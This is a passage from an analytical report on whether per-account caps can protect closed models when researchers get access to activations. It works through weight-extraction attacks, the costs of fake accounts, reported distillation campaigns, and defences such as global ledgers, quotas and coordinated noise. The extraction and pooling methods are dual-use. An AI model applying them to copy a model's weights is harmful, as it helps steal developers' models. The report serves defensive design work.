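They also trained copies of image classifiers on the originals' answers, with and without gradients. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. The advantage shrank to about a factor of ten for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered inputs, as some explanation tools do, gave almost no protection.

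Most of this advantage comes from the number of values in each answer. A digit image has 784 pixels, so one gradient contains 784 numbers, while the classifier's ordinary answer contains ten. An activation contains thousands. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the gradient of the first output is the row (2, −1, 3), so they could recover W from two gradients instead of three ordinary answers. But for a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, both methods take 8,192 queries. So gradients would probably add less to a service that already returns activations than one would expect from Milli and colleagues' figures. A cap on the numbers returned would be harder to evade than a cap on queries.

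### Obstacles to recovering a whole model

A system of linear equations cannot represent the nonlinear steps that a model applies between its matrices. If a service returns activations from every tenth layer, the attacker sees only the combined effect of many matrices and nonlinear steps.

Researchers have made most progress on small ReLU networks, where they can search for the borders between regions. Until recently, these attacks stalled at the third hidden layer. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes how to go deeper, but rounding errors remain the main limit on a complete attack. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) adds that such attacks typically need 64-bit numbers and so cannot handle the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. Rounding matters much less when an attacker solves for a single matrix. For example, Carlini and colleagues accurately recovered the last layers of 16-bit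 models.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee that an attack can recover its weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack gradients, hidden activations and some help from the true weights. On the largest artificial network they tested, the attack recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ordinary ReLU, and 51 to 57 when it used a variant called Leaky ReLU. Li and colleagues did far better on real language models because they had the input and output of every matrix and could solve for each one separately.

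Language models also use smoother functions than ReLU, which have no borders to search for. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, instead measured curvature, or how the output bends as the input changes. They sent chosen vectors to one feed-forward block, a pair of matrices with a smooth function between them, from a small image model. With 8,193 queries they recovered the directions of the block's 128 hidden units, with an average alignment of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. With another 12,000 queries they fitted a replacement block, and the model with the replacement agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

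This attack requires permission to insert arbitrary vectors into the middle of the model as well as to read activations. Some interpretability experiments require this too. The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of inputs, d. One set of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries, which is 8,193 for the 64 inputs in the experiment and about 134 million for 8,192 inputs.

Developers can add noise to the model's answers or round them more coarsely. Carlini and colleagues say enough noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. In Hasan and Vassilev's tests, both measures worked until the attacker spaced the queries further apart, which restored the average alignment to about 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. Colluders can also pool their answers to average out fresh noise, so an attacker needs more accounts but can still succeed.

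Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to each other, is harder still to recover. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover attention weights, but only in a simplified setting with no immediate practical use. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), recovering every weight remains impractical for models with billions of them. Someone who pools internal queries is therefore much more likely to recover individual layers or train a better imitation than to copy a frontier model completely.

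### Why five people learn less than five times as much

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, measured how users' knowledge of a model grows as they pool their queries. They worked with decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it, on the commercial service BigML. Their monitor recorded which parts of the input space each user's queries had covered and estimated how much of the tree any group of users could rebuild together.

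In one experiment, ten users ran the same extraction attack. After 1,000 queries each, the monitor estimated that the best-informed single user was 28% of the way to extracting the model. Three users together had reached 51%, and five had reached 69%. If their knowledge had added up without overlap, three users would have reached 84%, and five would have extracted the whole model before using all their queries.

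The likely reason is that ten users running the same attack will often explore the same branches of the tree, and the group learns little from a second visit to a branch. If each user had independently covered a random 28% of the tree, three would have reached 63% and five 81%. The actual figures were lower, so either the users overlapped more than chance would predict or the later ones had each covered less than 28%.

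A single matrix behaves differently. Each independent input-output pair adds as much information as the one before until the set is complete, and further pairs then only help average out errors. Overlap matters here too, because an input that is a linear combination of inputs the group already has adds no new equation. Real activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so a group without the complete set may still predict a layer's output well on ordinary text. Exact recovery therefore has a sharp threshold, though a useful imitation probably doesn't need to reach it and may improve gradually as pairs are added.

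Members of such a group need not share a goal. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for collusion between attackers on machine-learning systems. In its main example, one attacker sends a model many queries to find an input that fools it, and would normally throw the other answers away. A second attacker who wants to copy the model can buy those answers or share the cost of the queries. In this framework, an attacker may observe activations and gradients as well as predictions. The same trade could happen with an honest researcher's leftover data, since activations collected to study deception are just as useful for solving the equations that recover a model's weights.

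### Where a cap would have to sit

A cap has to be low enough to stop one person from recovering a layer and high enough for researchers to do their work. The next table compares these two requirements for a model of width 8,192 and a cap of 1,000 answers per person.

| Aim | Answers needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a simple probe | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Find the width, and the last layer up to G, from logits | Just over 8,192 | 9 |
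| Solve for one matrix with 8,192 inputs | 8,192 pairs | 9 |
| Find the ellipse of the last layer | 33.6 million | About 33,600 |
| Measure one feed-forward block by its curvature | 134 million | About 134,000 |
| Train a large dictionary | 40 billion | 40 million |

The last row refers to dictionary learning, a common method in interpretability research. It represents each activation as the sum of a few patterns from a large learned set, in the hope that each pattern stands for something a person can understand. This takes an enormous amount of data. In 2023 Anthropic trained a dictionary on 8 billion activation vectors from a toy model, each only 512 numbers long. In 2024 OpenAI trained one for GPT-4 on activations from 40 billion tokens, nearly five million times the 8,192 pairs needed to determine a matrix 8,192 numbers wide.

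No single cap both protects the weights and leaves enough room for research. A cap of 10,000 pairs would let one researcher solve for a matrix with 8,192 inputs, yet it would still rule out dictionary learning. A cap of 1,000 allows probes and other small studies, but nine people could pool their pairs to recover the same matrix.

Limiting the number of vectors may be the wrong approach, because building a dictionary takes billions of vectors that can all come from one point in the model, while solving for a matrix takes far fewer but needs them from both sides of it. A developer could in principle give each researcher a large allowance at one point and nothing at the neighbouring one. That would not prevent distillation, because anyone with billions of activations and the text that produced them can train a new network to imitate the layers below. The rule would also depend on researchers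 keeping their data apart. Two teams that built dictionaries on either side of the same matrix, from the same public text, could solve for the matrix by sharing their files.

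## Fake accounts, resold access and cooperating researchers

If each account is capped at 1,000 pairs, recovering a matrix with 8,192 inputs takes nine accounts, which could belong to one person or to nine researchers who share their data. In 2026 several AI companies accused rivals of copying their text models through thousands of accounts. There is less evidence about cooperation between genuine researchers, but it takes fewer people and no fraud.

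### Why one actor can pass as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that a computer that knows two others on a network only through their messages cannot be sure they are separate machines without a trusted authority. The only exceptions require conditions that no large network could realistically meet.

A computer without such an authority has two options. It can set the strangers a task that one machine could not manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment, or it can let members it already trusts vouch for newcomers. Douceur found weaknesses in both:

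- An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest machine can pass the test as ten machines, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest one.
- If the tests take place at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of machines by reusing the same computing power for each test.
- If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five attackers who are already members can vouch for any number of fakes.
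- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can get 20 identities accepted.

A developer faces similar problems when it has to tell people apart. An application form that takes an hour will not stop someone willing to spend nine hours on nine forms. If a research programme admits anyone two members sponsor, two dishonest members can bring in any number of invented colleagues.

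A developer can act as its own trusted authority, unlike the computers in Douceur's model. But online services often rely on another organisation instead, such as an email provider, a phone company or a university. Douceur calls this implicit certification and warns that an apparently unrelated change at the other organisation can undermine it. A university email address, for example, shows only that the university issued it. Some universities also give addresses to alumni and visitors, and one person may have several. Explicit certificates help only if the authority gives each person exactly one, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method of ensuring this.

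### What an extra identity costs

Suppose an attacker needs N answers, and the average account collects s answers before it reaches its cap or the developer bans it. The attacker then needs N/s accounts. If each attempt to open an account costs p, and a fraction r of the attempts succeed, the accounts cost

(N / s) × (p / r)

Bans lower s, so the attacker needs more accounts. The attacker who wants the 8,192-input matrix needs 17 accounts instead of nine if the developer bans each one halfway through its allowance. But the attacker keeps the answers a banned account has already collected and can continue from the same point with a new account.

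There is good evidence on the price of fake accounts. Many websites text a code to new users to check that they have a phone, and vendors sell the use of phone numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what these vendors charge for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Jerusalem Post reported that Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

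When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At the average US price and the lower success rate, a working account costs about $1.24. The table applies that price to a model of width 8,192 with a cap of 1,000 answers per account, and compares the result with a hypothetical service where each identity costs $100.

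| Aim | Accounts | Cost at $1.24 each | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for one matrix | 9 | $11 | $900 |
| Find the ellipse of the last layer | 33,600 | $42,000 | $3.4 million |
| Measure one feed-forward block by its curvature | 134,000 | $166,000 | $13 million |
| Collect enough activations for a large dictionary | 40 million | $50 million | $4 billion |

Making identities more expensive discourages anyone who needs tens of thousands of them but does little to stop someone who needs nine. The developer would have to make each of the nine cost more than $110,000 to raise the cost of recovering the matrix to $1 million.

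These are minimum costs for a service that checks only a phone number, because an attacker would also have to pay for the answers and for disguising the accounts. The Cambridge index covers social networks, shops and other consumer platforms. A place in a vetted research programme would presumably cost far more, but these vendors do not sell one, so we cannot estimate that cost from their prices.

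### Campaigns against text models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

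In June, Anthropic made a larger allegation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, a period that partly overlaps the one in the June letter. It also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. The table shows the cases for which Anthropic reported the numbers of both accounts and exchanges.

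| Accused company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before late February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 55 |
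| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |

A lifetime cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have stopped the average account in the February report. The Alibaba accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day, a rate that a busy human user might also reach. Individual accounts varied around these averages, and not all traffic from such accounts is distillation. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

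A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have had more effect on Alibaba's busiest day, when the average account was making exchanges fast enough to reach it in little more than a day. To make 151 million exchanges under that cap, Alibaba would have needed at least 151,000 accounts. At $1.24 each, they would have cost about $187,000, a small sum for a company of that size. Bans do not seem to have stopped Alibaba for long either. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

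Google and OpenAI have reported similar activity. Google said that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden chains of thought, dating back to at least the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

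*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI announced in November that it had been banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a small model on full reasoning and another on summaries and final answers. The copy trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. A copier can therefore learn more from the same number of queries when each answer contains more of the model's working. Activations contain still more of that working, but OpenAI's experiment did not test whether they would also help a copier.

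In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests across developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically when one route stopped working. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A limit enforced by one cloud provider would not count what the same actor takes through another.

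In all these cases, the accused companies collected text, both answers and written reasoning, and none of them is known to have had access to a closed model's activations. A developer running a research programme for an expected several hundred academics would notice 24,000 new accounts, but it might not notice nine extra ones.

Anthropic reported in February that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. Such programmes probably attract fraud because they offer better terms to people whose credentials are hard to check. A programme giving academics access to activations would have the same weakness and offer something more valuable.

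### Relayed requests and resold answers

A relay is a service that passes many people's requests through accounts it controls. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, so each account handled fewer than six a day on average. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

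The customers were contributing to a distillation campaign without knowing it. They had real questions, so their requests would have been more varied than the repetitive prompts Anthropic described in February, and harder to recognise as distillation.

Some companies obtained answers without sending the requests themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Buying transcripts requires no account, so limits on accounts don't prevent it. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the shell company's purpose was to collect its users' exchanges with the models.

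Scientists also use relays. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to a relay account with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Another platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the platform's operator returned within days. These were the cases that worried Anthropic. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

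This suggests that a service for reading activations could attract relays that serve scientists with ordinary aims who do not qualify for access. If a relay had only one researcher's account, its customers together would still get no more than that researcher's allowance. But an operator with nine accounts could save every answer and collect enough to solve for a matrix, even if no customer had asked for anything suspicious.

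### Denials and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed covered them in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, who said distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US agencies' allegations the day after they appeared, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

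Critics also see a double standard. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that American academics have trained models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models, and that the US company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor comparison is weak, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to use. Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) noted.

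Some American companies have also objected to the campaign against distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

Most of these objections concern whether distillation is wrong and how much Chinese models owe to it. They don't settle whether the accounts existed. Who ran the accounts is also in doubt. OpenAI linked part of the September campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It has not published the underlying records,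 so outsiders cannot check its counts. It also has a political interest in the results, because it uses them to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

Uncertainty about who was responsible matters less for judging whether per-account limits work. If thousands of accounts acted together, they would have defeated such a limit no matter who controlled them.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

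The closest precedent among genuine researchers comes from the ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a test server that scored how well research teams' programs recognised images. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test images secret. The rules let a team submit its program's guesses for scoring twice a week.

In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015. The rules allowed fewer than 50 in that period. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly lower than Google's 4.82%. The organisers asked the team not to submit again for a year, and Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

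Each score is an aggregate, like the counts in a private database, and reveals a little about the secret labels. If a team changes some of its guesses and its score rises, it learns that the changes were good on balance. With enough submissions, it can tune its program to these particular images, and its score then overstates how well the program recognises new ones. The limit of two submissions a week was meant to prevent this.

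Baidu's researchers were real people at a well-known company, so checking that each was a genuine researcher would not have solved the problem. They wanted to do better than a competitor, which is a common motive in science. A limit on the whole team would have covered all 30 accounts if the organisers had known which accounts belonged to it.

### Approved researchers who share too much

LLaMA leaked even though Meta had checked who received it. Meta announced the model, which came in four sizes with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It considered applications case by case from academics, government bodies, civil society and industrial laboratories. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta could not control what recipients did with the files, and one shared copy was enough to make the model public.

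A metered service would limit the damage from one such leak. A researcher with an allowance of 1,000 pairs can leak only those pairs, while an approved LLaMA user could leak the whole model. But several smaller leaks can add up, and the developer would probably notice them less easily than a complete model on a file-sharing network.

If a professor with the only approved account in a laboratory gives the password to four students, the cap still works because all five people draw on one allowance. But the developer no longer knows who has the data, and the students may keep copies when they move to other universities. If each of the five has their own account and they save their answers to the same drive, the developer knows who they are, but together they can collect five allowances' worth of answers.

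An intruder who steals a login gets whatever remains of that researcher's allowance. Anthropic describes a criminal case in which an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Breaking into the laboratory's shared drive could be worse, because the intruder would get the answers all five people had already collected, and the developer would see no unusual queries.

### Pooling through publication

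Researchers also pool data by publishing it. PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals, has required authors since 2014 to make the data behind their findings available, with some exceptions. If a paper depends on 1,000 activations from a closed model, a reader without access to that model cannot repeat the analysis unless the authors release those activations.

Published answers have already helped people copy text models. In March 2023 a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats. Fudan University cites Vicuna as an early American example of distillation. It is also an example of pooling without collusion, because the users were only showing their conversations to other people, and the Berkeley team could collect them without asking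 ChatGPT the questions again.

Activations would be harder to combine in this way. To solve for a matrix, someone needs its inputs and outputs for the same tokens, from the same version of the model. If 20 laboratories publish activations from different layers and prompts, the files may be of little use together. But scientists often standardise their work so that others can compare results. If they use the same test prompts and study the same few layers, one paper may supply the inputs for another's outputs. Keeping one version of the model available for years makes experiments easier to repeat, but it also gives researchers more time to publish activations that match.

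The amount of information released also depends on the form of the data. A probe trained on 1,000 activations is typically a single list of numbers, no longer than one activation. Publishing the probe lets others apply the same test to new activations without giving them the original 1,000, though they would need the originals to check how it was trained. An average over 1,000 prompts is equally short, but differencing can still expose the activations behind it.

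## Counting every account against one budget

A developer cannot stop researchers from combining their answers, but it can set its limits as if they already had. It keeps a global ledger, a running total of everything it has released to anyone, and refuses further requests once the total reaches a ceiling. For example, solving for a matrix with 8,192 inputs takes 8,192 input–output pairs. If the developer never releases more than 8,000 pairs for that matrix, the recipients cannot solve for it even by combining all their pairs, whether the pairs went to one person, nine fake accounts or forty laboratories.

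The drawback is that all researchers share one budget. If 400 researchers split 8,000 pairs equally, each gets only 20. How restrictive this is depends on what the developer counts against the budget.

### What to charge for

Researchers learn nothing extra by pooling identical answers, so the developer can store each answer and count it against the budget once, however many people ask for it. For example, it could give all 400 researchers the same 6,000 pairs from a standard set of prompts. That would use 6,000 of the 8,000 pairs in the budget, but each researcher would have 6,000 pairs to study instead of 20.

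The developer could also count only complete pairs of a matrix's inputs and outputs against the budget, and be generous with activations from a single point in the model, which are enough for dictionary learning. If the global ledger showed that a matrix's inputs had already been released, the developer could refuse everyone the matching outputs. This would still not prevent distillation, and the first team to pick a point would prevent everyone else from getting activations from neighbouring points.

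A ceiling just below 8,192 protects only the exact weights. A cautious developer would set a lower ceiling, since fewer pairs may be enough for a useful imitation. The ledger also has to cover every route to the model. If three cloud companies each kept their own ledger with a ceiling of 8,000, their customers could together collect 24,000 pairs.

### Limits within limits

A single total for everyone would let one user use it all up, so a developer would probably combine it with smaller limits. Zhang and He (2023) built such a system, *DProvDB*, for private databases. It keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each stored summary of the data, such as counts by age, gender and education. Each cell records how much of the privacy budget that analyst has used on that summary. There are limits on each row, each column and the whole table. In a service for model internals, the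 rows could be researchers and the columns matrices.

The rows can themselves be nested, as in this example for one matrix:

| Ledger | Limit (pairs) | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 200 | One researcher collecting for years |
| Project | 500 | Team members who each draw a full allowance |
| Institution | 1,000 | Several teams at one university pooling |
| Everyone | 8,000 | Pooling between universities, and whatever the other limits miss |

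Suppose a researcher who has used 150 pairs asks for 30 more. The researcher's total would be 180, which is allowed, but the project's total would rise from 480 to 510, which is over its limit. The developer refuses the request and should charge none of the four ledgers. If each ledger were checked and charged separately, the researcher would lose 30 pairs of personal allowance without receiving any answers.

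The smaller limits can add up to more than the ceiling. Twenty universities with 1,000 pairs each could claim 20,000, but some will not use their full allowance, and limits that added up to no more than the ceiling would leave the unused part idle. Zhang and He tested this approach with two analysts and a total epsilon of 3.2. When they raised the analysts' limits from 1.3 to 1.9 times the standard setting, the system answered over 15% more queries, while their fairness score fell by about 10%. The total stayed protected because the limit on the whole table did not change.

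Only the limit on all researchers combined works without knowing which group each researcher belongs to. A laboratory can get past the project limit by registering one project as three, but the answers it receives still count towards the combined limit of 8,000.

### Separate budgets can fail without collusion

*Big Bird* contains two proofs that, for differential privacy, separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. A developer may therefore need the global ledger even if it trusts its researchers not to share. The proofs concern the Attribution API, a draft World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. The browser records which ads its user saw and what the user bought, and advertisers receive only noisy totals. Each browser keeps a separate privacy budget for every advertiser that requests these totals.

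One proof concerns data that change in response to earlier answers. Suppose eleven companies each have an epsilon of 1, and a database may or may not contain one person's record. Ten of the companies each ask for a noisy count of the records. Any company that gets a count above one half reacts by doing something that creates a new record, such as showing more ads. About three of the ten will react if the person's record is absent, because of noise alone, and about seven will if it is present.

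The eleventh company then asks for its own noisy count. The true total is about three if the person is absent and about eight if present, so the answer reveals far more than it should. By the formula in the proof, the company's privacy loss is 4.7 instead of 1. With a hundred companies instead of ten, it would be about 38. The companies never shared their answers, but their behaviour changed the data in a way that reflected what they had learned.

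The other proof covers data that stay the same, such as the weights of a fixed model. It shows that adding a shared limit on top of separate budgets creates a new leak. Suppose many companies spend part of their budgets on a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high. A newcomer whose request the system refuses can infer that the value is probably high without spending any of its budget on that question. If each company has an epsilon of 1, the proof guarantees that the excess loss grows in step with the number of companies once there are 18 or more. Hiding the refusals does not fix the problem, because a version of the proof also covers systems that silently leave out records that have run out of budget and return a noisy answer anyway.

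Separate budgets are sound only if every company draws on completely separate data and the shared limit never blocks anyone. *Big Bird* calls this almost certainly unattainable. A single global budget avoids both failures because its total already includes whatever leaks from one company to another.

These proofs would not apply to a service that returned exact activations, because it would have no epsilon. But a researcher who was refused because the budget for layer 30 had run out could still guess that other teams had found something interesting there, perhaps before they had published it.

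### Eight accounts could lock everyone out

A shared budget creates a new risk: an attacker can use it up to lock out other researchers. If the ceiling is 8,000 pairs and each account may take 1,000, eight accounts can exhaust it. At the price of fake consumer accounts, this would cost about $10. The attacker does not need to learn anything from the answers. A competitor might want to stop a rival's research, or a team might want to prevent others from checking its results. Eight laboratories doing honest research would also exhaust the budget if each used its full allowance.

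The Attribution API had this weakness. Its designers had added a global limit to back up the per-advertiser limits, but any website can use the interface, and domain names are cheap. A malicious site could send a visitor through a series of domains it secretly controlled, each spending its own budget. With a global epsilon of 8 and an epsilon of 1 per advertiser, eight domains could use up the browser's budget in a single visit. Honest advertisers would then get empty reports for that user until the next period.

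Simple rate limits do not solve this. Most requests in the Attribution API use none of the privacy budget, because most ads never lead to a purchase, so a cap on requests would mainly block honest advertisers. A cap on how much of the budget can be used per hour would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one.

### Quotas tied to real users

*Big Bird* starts from what honest measurement looks like. A user sees an ad on one site and later buys something on another. Privacy loss should occur only when both have happened, so the browser enforces three further limits:

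- a quota for each site that shows ads
- a quota for each site that sells things
- a cap of two or three on the number of new sites that can open a quota after one deliberate action by the user, such as a click

Someone who owns a thousand domains can still open only two or three quotas per click. To use up the budgets of many browsers, the attacker needs many real people to visit and click repeatedly, and they are much harder to get than domain names.

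The researchers estimated how many sites a typical browser deals with and chose the smallest quotas that would leave most users unaffected. Quotas that accommodated 85% of devices in their data led to a global epsilon of 8, while accommodating 99% would have required 32. A research service would face the same choice, because a ceiling high enough for its heaviest users would weaken protection for everyone.

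The test of the design used 30 days of real records from Criteo, an advertising company, covering 1.4 million reconstructed devices. It added simulated attacks by someone who controlled the ten busiest sites and 25 Sybil domains. The table gives the median error in honest advertisers' measurements.

| Budget system | No attack | Attacker chooses Sybils at random | Attacker knows every remaining quota |
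|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Global budget, no quotas | 5.2% | 48.5% | About 48% |
| Global budget with quotas | 5.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |

Separate budgets do well in the table because attackers have no shared budget to drain, but they lack the global privacy guarantee. The attacker in the last column is a worst case because it would have to recognise every returning user and know exactly how much budget each browser had left.

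Extra fake domains made little difference once the quotas were in place. The all-knowing attacker caused an error of 29.4% with ten domains and no more with 100. Real visitors mattered more, as the error dropped from 29.0% to 10.9% when this attacker controlled the 41st to 50th busiest sites instead of the top ten. Quota size also mattered. Very small quotas blocked honest advertisers and raised the error to 14.0% without any attack, while large ones let the random attacker raise it to about 20%.

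The design does not protect a site that does business with the attacker, for example by running the attacker's ads. It also assumes that no attacker can gather large numbers of domains, clicks and users at once. *Big Bird* suggests that browsers could require sites to register with a trusted authority, which brings back the problem of checking identities.

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), still a working draft in its 10 September version, has adopted the quota design and now also describes the weaknesses of separate budgets. The risk that attackers would drain the global limit had been holding the draft back from wider review. Two of the draft's editors helped write *Big Bird*, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement, although the changes went through the W3C's public process.

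### What could replace a click in a research programme

A research service would need some event that occurs in honest researchers' normal work and is hard for an attacker to fake. Opening an account doesn't qualify. Better candidates are having a study plan approved, winning a grant or being hired by a university. Publishing a paper based on work done under one allowance could unlock the next, though this would favour established groups and delay newcomers.

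The Attribution quotas depend on two separate sites, and a developer could similarly ask for two confirmations. The university might confirm that the person works there, and a funder or review board that the project exists. A dishonest laboratory would then have to deceive both. The developer could also limit each approved project to adding two or three people, just as the browser limits new sites after a click.

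If each approved project unlocked 200 pairs, an attacker would need 40 approved projects, rather than eight accounts, to use up a ceiling of 8,000 pairs. This makes sabotage much harder, but 40 honest projects would also exhaust the budget.

The results from advertising probably overstate how well this would work. Each browser has its own budget, so an attacker has to drain them one at a time, and the harm grows with the number of users reached. A model has one set of weights and one shared budget, so an attacker who drains it affects every researcher. Browser budgets also reset each period because there is new data to protect. A model's weights stay the same, so a spent budget has to stay spent until the developer releases a new model. Even then, a version that shares most of its weights with the old one should not get a full new budget.

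### Noise that colluders cannot average away

A ledger can go further if the developer adds noise and coordinates it between researchers. Suppose a trusted researcher is allowed an answer whose noise has a variance of 1, and a less trusted one gets an answer to the same question with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so lower is better. If the developer draws the two errors independently, the researchers can take a weighted average, with 80% of the better answer and 20% of the worse one. The variance of the result is

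0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

Together they have a more accurate answer than the developer meant either to have. To prevent this, the developer can make the weaker answer by adding fresh noise with a variance of 3 to the stronger one. The less trusted researcher still gets a variance of 4, but comparing the two answers now reveals only the extra noise, which is unrelated to the secret. The two researchers can do no better than use the stronger answer alone, which has a variance of 1.

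If the weak answer has already been released when the trusted researcher asks, the developer measures again with a variance of 4/3 and gives the trusted researcher an answer made of 25% of the old result and 75% of the new one. This answer has a variance of exactly 1, and combining it with the weak answer doesn't improve it. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* extends the method to any number of answers in any order, as long as the developer stores the earlier ones. In a million simulated runs, the noise in uncoordinated releases grew as the same budget was split among more of them, while coordinated releases stayed as accurate as a single one.

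Some systems protect only partly against collusion. Zhang and He, for example, keep one accurate answer hidden and add fresh noise to it for each analyst. Even if all the analysts collude, they can learn no more than the hidden answer contains. But a group of less trusted analysts can average out their separate noise and get close to the hidden answer. The table shows the variance that colluders could reach under each approach.

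| Who pools | Independent noise | Fresh noise on a hidden answer (variance 1) | Fully coordinated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at variance 1, one at 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 answers at variance 4 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 4 |

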